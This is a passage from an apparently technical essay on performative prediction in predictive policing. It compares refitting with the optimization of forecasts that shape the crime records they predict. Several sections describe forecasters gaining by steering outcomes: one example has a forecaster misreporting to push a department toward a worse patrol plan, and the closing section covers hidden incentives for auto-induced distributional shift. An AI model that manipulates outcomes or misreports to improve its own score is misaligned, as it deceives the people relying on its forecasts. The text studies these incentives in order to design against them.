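The studies also provide little evidence about long-term effects. In Los Angeles, the algorithm kept selecting many of the same places. In Southwest, 97% of its cells were on its list again the next day, and 62% were still there after 30 days. But officers had the algorithm's list on only about half of the days because the maps alternated at random. A department that used it every day would give those cells about twice as many days of directed patrol. Offenders might learn to avoid those cells or get used to the police. Either response would change the records, but might not appear in a trial that switches maps from day to day.

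Finally, sending a patrol to one cell means taking it from somewhere else. Ratcliffe and colleagues note that dedicating cars to flagged cells may have slowed responses to calls elsewhere in the district and affected crime there. Jabri's method removes any change common to a whole district, so it would not detect harm spread evenly over the other cells. The distribution map includes those cells too, since their records also go into the next refit.

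## Where the lowest-error forecast would push crime

Minimizing performative risk, unlike refitting, could favor forecasts that lower error by making crime easier to predict. Whether this would increase or reduce crime depends on how common crime already is and how the department measures error. The cells below use invented numbers, so they can show the direction of the effect but not its size in a real city.

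### The direction rule

In the single-cell model, a forecast θ leads to a crime rate of q = b + κθ, and the stable forecast equals the crime rate that it leads to. If a department starts from the stable forecast and raises it slightly, the performative risk changes at the rate

κ(1 − 2θ)

per unit of forecast. Since a small step from the stable forecast adds almost no miscalibration, the slope comes entirely from the unpredictability q(1 − q), which changes by 1 − 2q per unit of crime, while crime changes by κ per unit of forecast.

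Suppose the stable forecast is below one half. If patrols deter crime, error falls as the forecast rises, so the optimal forecast is higher than the stable one, and the extra patrols reduce crime. If patrols mainly discover incidents, error rises with the forecast, so the optimal forecast is lower, and recorded crime falls because fewer officers are there to record it. When the stable forecast is above one half, both directions reverse, and recorded crime rises in either case.

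The sign of κ therefore decides whether the forecast goes up or down, but not what happens to crime. When κ is below ½ and the optimal forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, moving from the stable to the optimal forecast changes the crime rate by

−κ²(1 − 2θ_S)/(2(1 − 2κ))

The κ in front is squared, so its sign has no effect. The optimum moves recorded crime towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to the stable rate.

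| b | κ | Stable forecast (and crime rate) | Optimal forecast | Crime rate under the optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 15.4% | 21.9% | 13.4% |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 61.5% | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 71.4% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.3% | 0% | 10.0% |

The cell with b = 0.8 is the one that should worry a police department. Patrols deter crime there, but the optimal forecast understates the risk, so fewer patrols come and crime stays higher. The cell has six or seven more crimes per 1,000 weeks than it would under the stable forecast, while squared error falls by less than 0.001.

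In the two cells with positive κ, the crime rate is the recorded rate. With b = 0.5, the optimal forecast overstates the risk by 11 percentage points, and the additional officers add incidents to the records. With b = 0.1, the optimal forecast is zero, so there are no extra patrols and the records contain only the incidents that would have been recorded anyway. Actual crime could be the same under both forecasts.

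If κ is between ½ and 1, the direction is the same, but the optimum goes all the way to 0 or 1.

The rule also holds for scoring rules other than squared error. Chan tested squared error and two other proper scoring rules on events whose probability moves towards the forecast. The best-scoring forecast was too high for probabilities above one half and too low for those below. The pattern reversed in a second model, where extreme forecasts push the event's probability back towards one half, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote.

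### Small cells and large areas

In the field studies, flagged cells had a serious crime in about 1% of shifts. That rate is far below one half, so less recorded crime would mean lower squared error. At a rate of 1%, the unpredictability is 0.0099, almost the same as the rate. Minimizing squared error in such cells is therefore close to minimizing the number of recorded crimes.

With b = 0.012 and κ = −0.4, the stable forecast is about 0.9%. If the straight-line model is taken literally, raising the forecast above that keeps lowering the error until crime reaches zero, at a forecast of 3%. No department could do this in every cell, because higher forecasts do not create more officers. The straight line would also probably stop fitting long before crime reached zero.

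The direction also depends on the size of the area. Suppose 100 neighboring cells each have a 1% chance of a crime during a shift, independently of each other. The chance of at least one crime among them is 63%. A yes-or-no forecast for the whole area would be above one half, so more crime would lower its expected squared error, although grouping the cells doesn't change the crime in them.

Forecasting the number of crimes avoids this reversal. If the variance of the count equals its average, as in the standard Poisson model, the count gets harder to predict as crime rises, so minimizing squared error always pushes toward fewer recorded crimes. For the loss that PredPol's fitting procedure uses, the slope at the stable forecast is −κ·log θ, which also pushes toward fewer recorded crimes as long as the cell averages less than one incident per period.

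### The hit rate can favor more recorded crime

Crime forecasting researchers often use the hit rate instead of squared error. *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods* (2018), a winning entry in a US National Institute of Justice competition, calls it the simplest measure of accuracy. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (2018) used it to choose the parameters of a crime model for Bogotá. That test compared forecasts with existing records from September 2017, so a forecast could not improve its score by changing them. A forecast can do so when a department calculates the hit rate from records made while patrols follow the map.

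Suppose a department has one patrol and two cells, and the patrol goes to whichever cell the software flags. Cell A has a recorded crime in 10% of shifts without a patrol and 9% of shifts with one, because patrols prevent some crime. Cell B has a recorded crime in 8% of shifts without a patrol and 12% of shifts with one, because officers discover incidents that nobody would have reported.

| Over 1,000 shifts | Recorded crimes in A | Recorded crimes in B | Hit rate |
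|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol in A | 90 | 80 | 52.9% |
| Patrol in B | 100 | 120 | 54.5% |

Refitting keeps whichever cell the department flagged first, because the flagged cell has more recorded crime in either case. An optimizer that maximizes the hit rate picks B, where patrols create the most records. The department then records 50 more crimes but fails to prevent the 10 that a patrol in A would have prevented. An optimizer that minimizes squared error picks A, because with accurate forecasts the two cells' errors add up to 0.156 if the patrol is in A and 0.196 if it is in B.

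The scores rank the options differently because a recorded crime in a flagged cell usually adds to squared error but always raises the hit rate. Leaving discovered incidents out of the data would fix the problem in this example. If B's reported rate stayed at 8% even with a patrol there, the hit rate for B would fall to 44%, and the optimizer would choose A.

Scoring forecasts by hit rate would not fix the problem in general. A prevented crime cannot count as a hit, so the hit rate also penalizes deterrence. Suppose two cells each have a reported crime in 10% of shifts without a patrol, and patrols halve crime in one but have no effect in the other. Flagging the cell where patrols work gives a hit rate of 33%, while flagging the cell where they have no effect gives 50%.

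Other standard measures do not correct this. The predictive accuracy index, which *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* (2020) describes, divides the hit rate by the share of the city that the software flagged. It accounts for area because, as *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* (2020) explains, a large hotspot can have a high hit rate simply by covering more crime, yet be too big to patrol effectively. A and B are the same size, so B still scores higher, 1.09 to 1.06. The prediction efficiency index divides this score by the highest possible for the same flagged area. Both choices score 100%, because the flagged cell always has the most recorded crime.

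### Optimizing compared with ordinary refitting

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, studied what minimizing performative risk does to yes-or-no events. They measure probabilities as distances from one half. If s is the event's distance without any influence from forecasts, a forecast at distance θ moves the event to

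p = αθ + (1 − |α|)s

where α is the strength of the influence and plays the same part as κ. For α below ½, the optimal forecast is

θ* = (1 − |α|)s/(1 − 2α)

or the nearest possible forecast if that lies outside the range. For α of ½ or more, it is always 0% or 100%.

They compare this with a naive forecaster, which repeats the last observed rate, as refitting does. Here are the results of one round for an event that would have a 30% chance without any influence:

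| Influence | Naive forecast | Outcome | Optimal forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 15% | 25.5% |
| α = −0.3 | 30% | 42% | 41% | 39% |

With positive influence, the naive forecast is exactly right and does not change the event. The optimal forecast is 10 points too low and changes the event, but it has a lower squared error, 0.201 instead of 0.210. With negative influence, the naive forecast is off by 12 points, while the optimal forecast is off by less than 3 and changes the event less.

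This comparison covers only one round of naive forecasting. Over many rounds, the naive forecast becomes accurate whether the influence is positive or negative, while the optimal forecast stays biased. With negative influence, the optimal forecast still leaves the event closer to its original rate than the naive forecast does. Tsoy and colleagues warn that minimizing performative risk can have larger side effects than ordinary refitting. In policing, this warning applies mainly to records that patrols inflate, and less to crimes that patrols deter.

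If the software updates its forecasts faster than people react to them, a forecast's influence comes too late to affect its own score. Tsoy and colleagues find that the best forecast for a single round is then the current rate. With two rounds, the best final forecast is still accurate, but the best first forecast is biased because it can make the second round easier to predict. If a crime forecaster updated daily and offenders took weeks to notice a change, it would gain from influencing crime only if its score covered a long enough period. With strong negative influence and fast updates, the optimal forecasts can swing between the two extremes indefinitely.

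These formulas assume that the optimizer knows how the event responds to forecasts. Tsoy and colleagues tested the case where it doesn't by simulating reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which forecasts score best. The event had a 70% chance without influence, α was 0.15, and the program received 100 outcomes after each forecast. For trials lasting one round, the formulas give an optimal forecast of 74.3% and an outcome probability of 70.6%, and the program settled close to those values after a period of exploration.

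In a second version, which was a single continuous run, the program chose between forecasts of 0% and 100% at random for the first four steps. It then estimated the response and used the best forecast according to its estimates. The results also approached the predicted values. However, the simulated response really was linear, which made it much easier to learn than a city's response to its police.

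### Why optimal forecasts are almost never accurate

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an optimal forecast is accurate only by coincidence. Shifting an accurate forecast slightly changes the outcome, and the forecast can be optimal only if that change leaves the expected score the same, whichever way the forecast moves. If the outcome's response to the forecast is drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of this is zero, except for forecasts at the edge of the possible range.

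In their five-outcome simulations, the distance between the optimal forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 but varied widely. It exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the 948 cases that finished within the time limit. The distance from the optimal to the stable forecast averaged 0.152. Errors tended to be larger when influence was stronger, but the correlation was only 0.31, and the location of the stable forecast mattered more. This fits the direction rule, which depends on the distance from one half as well as on κ.

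Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable forecasts because a reader can rely on a forecast that matches the outcome. This helps a police commander decide how many officers a 20% risk justifies, at least where the records reflect crime more than patrols.

A scoring method can also remove the incentive to influence crime. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes scoring only the miscalibration. If a department observes a cell for n weeks, and a share p̂ of them have a crime, the score for a forecast f is

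(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

Subtracting the difference that chance alone would produce gives every accurate forecast an average score of zero, however unpredictable crime is. Making crime more predictable therefore does not improve the score.

When several forecasts would each be accurate, ordinary scores still reward some more than others. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a startup whose investors read a forecast of its success. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if published, so a forecaster that picks one also picks the startup's chance of success. Heitzig proposes that the forecaster instead use a fixed rule to report a set of probabilities.

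The same choice arises in the cut-off cell where patrols raise recorded crime, so that forecasts of 10% and 20% are both stable. The 10% forecast has the lower squared error (0.09 versus 0.16), so an optimizer limited to accurate forecasts would choose it and keep patrols away.

### When refitting ends at the worst forecast

The choice between the stable and optimal forecasts hardly matters when they are close together. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, which is small when forecasts have little influence. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show that this limit can guarantee little when the influence is stronger.

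In their example, the outcome is z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², where θ must lie between −R and R. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

Each refit multiplies θ by εβ/γ, so refitting converges to θ = 0 if ε is below γ/β. But if ε is above γ/(2β), the risk is highest at θ = 0. Refitting therefore converges to the model with the highest risk when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

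Suppose β and γ are both 1, ε is 0.75 and R is 10. The best models are at 10 and −10, with a risk of −25 (losses can be negative here). If a department starts with the model at 10, the first refit moves it to 7.5, where the risk is −14, and the second moves it to 5.6, where the risk is −8. Each refit raises the risk toward zero. The bound by Perdomo and colleagues allows a distance of 15 between the stable and optimal models, but no permitted model is more than 10 away from zero, so the bound rules out nothing. The loss from refitting grows without limit as R increases.

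For the single cell, the same range is κ between ½ and 1, as in the earlier example with b = 0.2 and κ = 0.6. Values this high require patrols that add many discovered incidents to the records. Deterrence cannot make a stable forecast between 0 and 1 the highest point of the performative risk in the single-cell model, because the risk is bowl-shaped when κ is negative. If κ is between −1 and 0, the stable and optimal forecasts are also at most 17 percentage points apart. Miller and colleagues prove more generally that, for a class of responses that includes the single cell, the performative risk is bowl-shaped whenever ε is at most γ/(2β).

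### Crime prevented as the objective

Stability and optimality both concern how well forecasts match records, not how much crime patrols prevent. Departments send out patrols to reduce crime, so a better match is useful only if it helps with that. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that institutions should judge predictive models as parts of the interventions they lead to, since pursuing accuracy alone can harm the people a system is meant to help. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) makes a similar point about mapping crime hotspots, where any reduction in crime depends on the quality of what the police do there.

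A cell's risk can be a poor guide to what a patrol would achieve there. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) examines more generally when predicting an outcome helps someone choose an intervention. Suppose patrols reduce crime from 10% to 9% of shifts in a busy cell, and from 5% to 2% in a quieter one. A patrol then prevents 10 crimes per 1,000 shifts in the busy cell and 30 in the quiet one, so a department that minimized the number of crimes would patrol the quiet cell. Refitting instead sends the patrol to the busy cell and keeps it there, because that cell has more recorded crime wherever the patrol goes. Patrolling the busy cell also gives the higher hit rate, at 64% compared with 17% for the quiet cell.

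Accuracy can conflict with what the department wants. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* gives an abstract example that is easy to adapt to policing. One patrol plan gives a 50% chance of a week without serious crime, and another gives 25%. The department asks for a forecast for each plan and adopts the one with the higher number. Honest forecasts lead it to the better plan, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better plan and 25% for the worse one, the department adopts the worse plan and the expected error falls to 0.19. The department can't detect the false forecast from its records, because it never tries the better plan.

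Perdomo notes that the loss can instead depend on the outcome alone. For crime, the loss could be 1 if a crime occurs and 0 if it does not. The performative risk of a forecast is then the crime rate it leads to, b + κθ.

The optimal "forecast" for a cell where patrols deter crime is then whatever number brings enough patrols to reduce crime as far as possible, and it no longer measures risk. When patrols are limited, the optimum is to send them where they prevent the most crime. Stability, however, no longer distinguishes between models. The number of crimes in any given set of records is already fixed, so every model has the same loss on those records. Every model is therefore stable, and refitting cannot favor one over another.

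A department could also combine the two objectives by adding c times the number of crimes to the squared error. The slope at the stable forecast then becomes κ(1 + c − 2θ). If c is at least 1 and κ is below ½, the optimum never moves recorded crime above its stable rate. In the cell with b = 0.8 and κ = −0.3, setting c to 1 raises the optimal forecast from 59% to 69%, and crime falls to 59.4%, below the stable rate of 61.5%. But refitting would return the same stable forecast whatever the penalty c.

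*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* proposes scoring the forecaster mainly on how well the chosen plan turns out, with a small added reward for accuracy. If that reward is smaller than the difference in results between any two plans, the forecaster can never gain by steering the department to a worse one. The reward also keeps the forecast for the chosen plan accurate. This method requires a separate forecast for each plan and some knowledge of how much the plans' results differ.

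Counting recorded crimes instead of actual ones would bring back part of the original problem. If patrols reduce offenses but raise recorded crime, an optimizer that minimized recorded crime would withdraw them. Counting only incidents reported to the police would avoid this, but it would also reward patrols that made residents less willing to call.

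## What a forecaster would need in order to reach the optimum

Every optimal forecast so far came from a formula that contains κ. A police department does not know κ, and refitting does not estimate it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists the unknown distribution map among the main obstacles to performative optimality. A forecaster can overcome this obstacle only by learning how the records would change under forecasts it is not currently using.

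### The two terms of the gradient

The gradient of the performative risk is the rate at which the risk changes as the model's parameters change. The parameters affect both the loss and the data, so the gradient has two terms:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ)·∇log p_θ(z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here p_θ(z) is the probability of the record z when the model θ is in use. In the first term, the model being scored changes while the data stay fixed, and in the second, the data change while the scored model stays fixed. These are the small-step versions of what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering.

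For the single cell with crime rate q = b + κθ, the two terms are

2(θ − q) + κ(1 − 2θ)

Refitting computes only the first term and stops where it is zero, at θ = q. In the deterrence cell with b = 0.2 and κ = −0.3, this happens at a forecast of 0.154. The second term there is −0.21, so raising the forecast by 0.01 would lower the error by about 0.002. At the optimal forecast of 0.219, the two terms are 0.17 and −0.17, so they cancel.

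More records do not help, because cells with very different responses can produce the same records under the same forecast:

| b | κ | Crime rate under a forecast of 0.154 | Optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 15.4% | 0.219 |
| 0.154 | 0 | 15.4% | 0.154 |
| 0.108 | 0.3 | 15.4% | 0 |

A department with a century of records from this forecast would know the crime rate very precisely but still could not tell which row described its situation.

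More rounds of refitting do not help either. The early rounds use different forecasts, so their records contain information about κ, but refitting does not use it. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) explains that retraining uses the shifted data without accounting for how the next deployment would shift the data again.

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) simulates a seller who sets prices for five goods, with demand falling as prices rise. Refitting ignores this effect and treats the latest demand as fixed, so it sets every price to the maximum allowed and leaves it there.

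### When downhill steps lead to the optimum

A forecaster with both terms could lower its performative risk step by step. This process is guaranteed to reach the optimum only if the performative risk is convex (bowl-shaped). Otherwise, it may stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest point.

Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk has a curvature of at least γ − 2εβ, with the same constants as in the convergence theorem for refitting. The risk is therefore convex if ε ≤ γ/(2β), which is half the limit for refitting. The single-cell example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Its squared error is θ² − 2θq + q, and the θ² term has a curvature of 2. Because q changes with θ, the −2θq term contributes −2κθ², which reduces the curvature by 4κ. The total curvature is 2 − 4κ, which reaches zero when κ is ½.

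The limit has to cover the worst direction of response, but deterrence makes κ negative, which adds curvature to the risk. In the earlier cell with b = 0.5 and κ = −1.2, refitting makes the forecast swing ever more widely, yet the risk is convex, with its minimum at a forecast of 0.324. The error there is 0.144, compared with 0.176 at the stable forecast, which refitting cannot reach.

The theorem also requires mixture dominance. For any fixed forecast, the expected loss on records from a model halfway between two others must be no higher than on an even mix of records from those two. A straight-line response always meets this condition, but a patrol cut-off can break it. With a cut-off at 0.15, a forecast of 0.10 leads to crime in 20% of weeks and a forecast of 0.16 leads to crime in 10%, for an average of 15%. The halfway forecast of 0.13 leads to crime in 20% of weeks.

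Location-scale families escape the limit on ε. In such a family, the model shifts or stretches the data by amounts that are linear in its parameters, while the underlying random draw stays the same. Suppose the number of crimes in an area is a + κθ plus noise that the forecast does not affect. For any given noise, the squared error is

(a + noise − (1 − κ)θ)²

This is the square of a linear function of θ, so it never curves downwards, however large κ is. The yes-or-no cell is different because its variance, q(1 − q), curves downwards as the crime rate changes. The limit would not apply to forecasts of crime counts even if the variance equaled the mean, as in the Poisson model, because the variance would then add only a linear term to the risk.

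The stable and optimal forecasts can differ even when the problem is convex. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, the outcome averages 10 and its standard deviation is half the forecast. Refitting gives 10, but the optimal forecast is 8, because a lower forecast makes the outcome vary less.

### Searching by trial deployments

The simplest way to find the optimum doesn't require a model of the response. The department deploys two different forecasts, scores each on the records collected while it was in use, and moves towards the better one. In the deterrence cell, forecasts of 0.10 and 0.20 have errors of 0.146 and 0.124, so the forecast should go up.

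When the model has many parameters, a common version nudges all of them at once in a random direction and multiplies the resulting loss by that direction. The average of these products over many nudges gives the gradient of a slightly smoothed risk. *Partially Performative Prediction* analyzes a version that needs only one trial model per round and allows the distribution map to change over time.

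These derivative-free methods reach the optimum if the risk is convex, but slowly. To get within Δ of the lowest risk with d parameters, they need a number of records that grows roughly as d²/Δ². In a credit-scoring simulation by Miller and colleagues, the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million records. (The program that Tsoy and colleagues simulated did learn near-optimal forecasts by trial and error, but for a single event.)

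### Estimating the response first

Miller and colleagues propose a faster method for data that shift linearly with the model:

1. Deploy a series of randomly chosen models and estimate the shift from their records by least squares.
2. Deploy a model with all parameters at zero to collect data without the shift.
3. Add the estimated shift for each candidate model to those data, and choose the model with the lowest loss.

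The third step happens entirely on a computer. The number of records needed grows only as d/Δ, if the data have about as many dimensions as the model. In the credit-scoring simulation, a few thousand records were enough.

The same method works for the deterrence cell. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.3 lead to crime in 17% and 11% of weeks, respectively. A straight line through these points gives b = 0.2 and κ = −0.3, and the formula then gives an optimal forecast of 0.219.

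The weak point is the assumption that the response is linear. Lin and Zrnic study what happens when the assumed response is wrong in *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023). Their method fits any chosen family of responses to data from trial deployments, then optimizes as if the fitted response were correct. They prove that the resulting risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most twice the sum of two errors: a statistical error from limited data, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n records, and a misspecification error from the choice of family, which no amount of data removes.

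Suppose crime falls from 20% of weeks to 14% as the forecast rises from 0 to 0.1, but further patrols deter no more crime. A department that tries only forecasts of 0 and 0.1 will estimate κ as −0.6 and choose a forecast of 0.227, with an error of 0.128. Ordinary refitting would have settled at 0.14, the true optimum, with an error of 0.120. Optimizing with a wrong estimate of the response can therefore be worse than ignoring the response. Lin and Zrnic advise spreading the trial models widely, which would have revealed here that deterrence levels off.

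### Estimating the response along the way

Izzo and colleagues introduced performative gradient descent, which uses information from the forecaster's own updates. It requires a known type of distribution, such as a normal distribution whose average depends on the model in an unknown way. After a few ordinary gradient steps, the method estimates the current average in each round and uses the ratio of recent changes in the average to recent changes in the parameters to compute the second term of the gradient. It then updates the model using both terms.

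In the deterrence cell, this ratio is κ = −0.3, as in Hardt's estimate from two successive refits. At the second forecast, 0.14, the first term is −0.036 and the second is −0.216. Both are negative, which favors a higher forecast, and the second stays negative after the first turns positive.

With a year of weekly records under each forecast, the estimate of κ has a standard error of about 1.2, four times κ. Larger steps would reduce this error, but the response may not be linear over a larger range. The method also needs at least as many past updates as the model has parameters. Izzo and colleagues' main proof covers the case of one parameter, normally distributed data and a convex risk.

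*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other distributions, including the yes-or-no and Poisson data that suit crime. The method deploys each parameter slightly above and slightly below its current value. It does not need a convex risk, but it guarantees only a point where the gradient is close to zero, which may not be the optimum. In the paper's comparison, its worst-case sample requirement grows at the same rate as that of Hikima and Takeda's 2025 derivative-free method, but the new method converged faster in experiments.

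Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, drop the assumption about the type of distribution. They compute the first term from current records and the known loss, and use trial deployments only to estimate the second. The method then chooses a step within a set distance limit and deploys the resulting model. If the risk falls about as much as predicted, the method keeps the new model and may allow a longer step next time. If not, it returns to the old model and reduces the limit. This guards against a wrong local estimate, but the method is again guaranteed only to reach a point where the risk is nearly flat.

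Each step takes d + 2 deployments. With a separate background rate for each of 5,000 cells, one step would take almost 14 years at one deployment a day. The method of Hamaguchi and colleagues needs 2d + 1 deployments per step, which would take 27 years. To shorten this, a department would have to assume that many cells respond alike, which brings back some of the risk of a wrong model.

When the department flags a fixed number of cells, a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the list of flagged cells unchanged. The second term is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the whole effect of the forecast comes from the jumps that occur when the list changes. A method that relied on very small parameter changes would then do no better than refitting. The department could smooth the response by choosing cells in a lottery that favors higher scores.

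### Ruling out forecasts without trying them

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, offer a method that does not need convexity. After deploying a model θ, the department can score any other model θ′ on the same records. If it knows the sensitivity ε, it also knows how far the records could move under θ′:

DPR(θ, θ′) − Lε|θ − θ′| ≤ PR(θ′) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) + Lε|θ − θ′|

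L is again the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The method discards any model whose lower limit is above the lowest upper limit found so far. It then tries models spread across the remaining range and repeats this with finer spacing and more precise estimates.

Suppose the department deploys the stable forecast of 0.154 in the deterrence cell, where L is 1 and ε is 0.3. A forecast of 0.6 would have an error of 0.329 on the current records. Even if the records shifted as favorably as L and ε allow, its error would be 0.195, which is still above the stable forecast's error of 0.130. The same comparison rules out every forecast above 0.454, so the department can discard all of them after one deployment.

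The method keeps regret low, where regret is the total amount by which the deployed models' performative risk exceeds the optimal model's. (The no-regret learners described earlier were compared with the best fixed model on the same records, which is an easier standard.) The method's last model is also close to optimal, but in the worst case the number of deployments needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With five parameters, halving the guaranteed limit on excess risk can take 128 times as many deployments.

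The department also has to supply a value for ε. If it assumed 0.05 instead of 0.3, it would discard every value above 0.204 after the first deployment, including the optimum. A higher guess is safer but rules out fewer values. No finite ε exists if the department assigns patrols by a cut-off.

### When past records are enough

Trials may be unnecessary if past forecasts already varied enough. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) fit a second model that predicts the outcome from the inputs and the logged forecast. If this model captures the forecast's effect, an analyst can use it to estimate what would have happened under a different forecast.

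In general, it cannot do so. If the software gives every cell with the same history the same forecast, the records never show such a cell under any other forecast. High crime might then come from the history or from the response to the forecast, and both explanations fit equally well. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations that break the tie:

- The forecasts include some randomness, so similar cells get different forecasts. The analyst can then judge new models whose forecasts stay within the range already tried for each kind of cell.
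- The forecast is a more complicated function of the inputs than the direct effect of those inputs on crime. For example, if crime depends on past burglaries in a straight line but the forecast also uses their square, any curve in the outcome must come from the forecast.
- The forecast takes separate values, such as flagged and unflagged, while everything else changes smoothly. A jump in crime at the boundary is then the effect of the flag.

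The second and third situations also require the direct effect of the inputs and the effect of the forecast to add together without interacting. All three situations worked in simulations based on census income data. When none of them held, predictions for a new model were worse with the forecast as an input than without it.

PredPol's flags fit the third situation, but only cells close to the boundary provide good evidence. Jabri's version of this comparison had to use reconstructed scores. A department that wanted to use its past records would need to save the score of every cell, flagged or not, along with the model version and the patrols that followed.

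Two assumptions in the analysis fit policing poorly. The first is that forecasts do not affect the inputs. PredPol's inputs are records of past incidents, and earlier patrols may have prevented some incidents and discovered others. The second is that the forecast for one cell does not affect crime in another.

### The size of a patrol trial

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that someone deploying a model would not need to interact with the real world if they could simulate in enough detail how it responds to the model. For crime, such a simulation would need evidence about how patrols change the records. If past records cannot provide that evidence, the deployer has to test each trial model by using it to direct patrols in a real city.

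Jabri's estimates give an idea of the scale. Flagged cells had 9.3 serious crimes per 1,000 shifts, and flagging prevented about 3, so the rate without it would be about 12.3. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cell-shifts in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.0123 and p₂ = 0.0093, this is 7.84 × 0.02136/0.000009, or about 18,600. The trial would therefore need roughly 19,000 cell-shifts with patrols and as many without. A city with ten districts and 24 high-risk cells in each could assign half of the cells to each group on every shift. At one shift a day, the trial would last about five months, or more than four years if only one district took part.

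That trial would test only whether flagging a cell has any effect. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 80,000 cell-shifts per group. Crimes also cluster in time and place, so real trials would need more data than calculated with this formula.

By the same calculation, a good response model reduces the records needed. In the deterrence cell, detecting that a forecast of 0.20 has a lower error than one of 0.10 would take about 2,200 weeks of records under each. If the department can assume a straight-line response, it can try forecasts of 0 and 0.4 instead. Crime then differs by 12 percentage points, and about 130 weeks under each would be enough to detect the difference. If the department pooled 260 similar cells, half under each forecast, one week would supply the same amount of data, provided that crime adjusted at once and the cells did not affect each other.

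### Displacement and slow responses

Patrolling one cell may well affect crime in others. Suppose patrols reduce crime in one group of cells from 12 to 9 per 1,000 shifts, but one of those three crimes moves to the unpatrolled group, which rises from 12 to 13. The trial would measure a difference of 4, although patrols prevented only 2. If deterrence spread to the unpatrolled cells instead, the trial would understate the benefit. Jabri found no sign of displacement to adjacent cells, but offenders could move further.

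A department that allowed for every possible effect between 5,000 cells would have to estimate 25 million responses. It could instead assume that patrols have one effect inside the patrolled cell and another on its neighbors. It could also randomize whole districts, which keeps most displacement within one group but leaves few units to compare, as in the inconclusive Philadelphia trial.

Limited patrol time links the cells even if offenders never move, so a department can rarely change one parameter's effect on its own.

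Trials need to be longer when crime responds slowly. If crime moves a tenth of the remaining way to its new level each week, only 34% of the change has happened after four weeks, and a true κ of −0.3 measured then would look like −0.10. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) adapts performative gradient descent to populations that respond gradually. A department would still have to observe the response for long enough to estimate it, while other causes of crime kept changing.

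### The ethics of trial forecasts

In the trial above, the unpatrolled group would have about 56 serious crimes that patrols could have prevented, if Jabri's estimate is right. Residents of the patrolled cells would face other burdens, such as more stops and arrests. Neither group could easily opt out. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention similar concerns about welfare and harm to others as reasons not to randomize predictions, such as by assigning interest rates to loan applicants at random.

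Some experimental designs disrupt policing less. The Los Angeles trial randomized between two maps, so officers had cells to patrol every day. A department could also limit the lottery to cells near the cut-off, where predicted risks are similar. This would measure the effect of patrols on borderline cells but provide little information about the busiest ones. A response model that lumps neighborhoods together can also cause harm because, as Lin and Zrnic warn, it may represent some demographic groups poorly.

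Police already have to choose between patrol plans without knowing which works better, and a trial comparing the plans could prevent crime for years afterwards. Withholding patrols to make a forecast more accurate is much harder to justify. In the deterrence cell, reaching the optimum only lowers squared error from 0.130 to 0.123, and residents would notice only any accompanying change in crime or policing.

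## How model selection could optimize influence without anyone intending it

A department could search for the optimal forecast on purpose, by deploying trial models and measuring how crime responds. But the simplest version of that search is the same as ordinary product testing, in which someone tries two forecasters in the field and keeps the one with the lower error. A vendor could do this for years without asking how forecasts affect crime.

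The inner loop refits each model without accounting for the model's influence on the data. An outer loop is any process that compares models by their results after deployment and keeps the better ones, so it may favor models whose influence on the data improves their results.

### Present and hidden incentives

This idea comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The paper defines an incentive for a behavior as present if the behavior would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior more often than by chance. Otherwise it is hidden. For example, a model would score better if it fitted the test data directly, so that incentive is present, but developers hide it by keeping the test data out of training.

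A refit crime forecaster is in a similar position. In the deterrence cell from earlier sections (b = 0.2, κ = −0.3), a forecast somewhat above the stable one would have a lower error, so there is an incentive to bring in more patrols. But the fitting step compares forecasts on existing records, so it does not account for the link between a higher forecast and more predictable crime.

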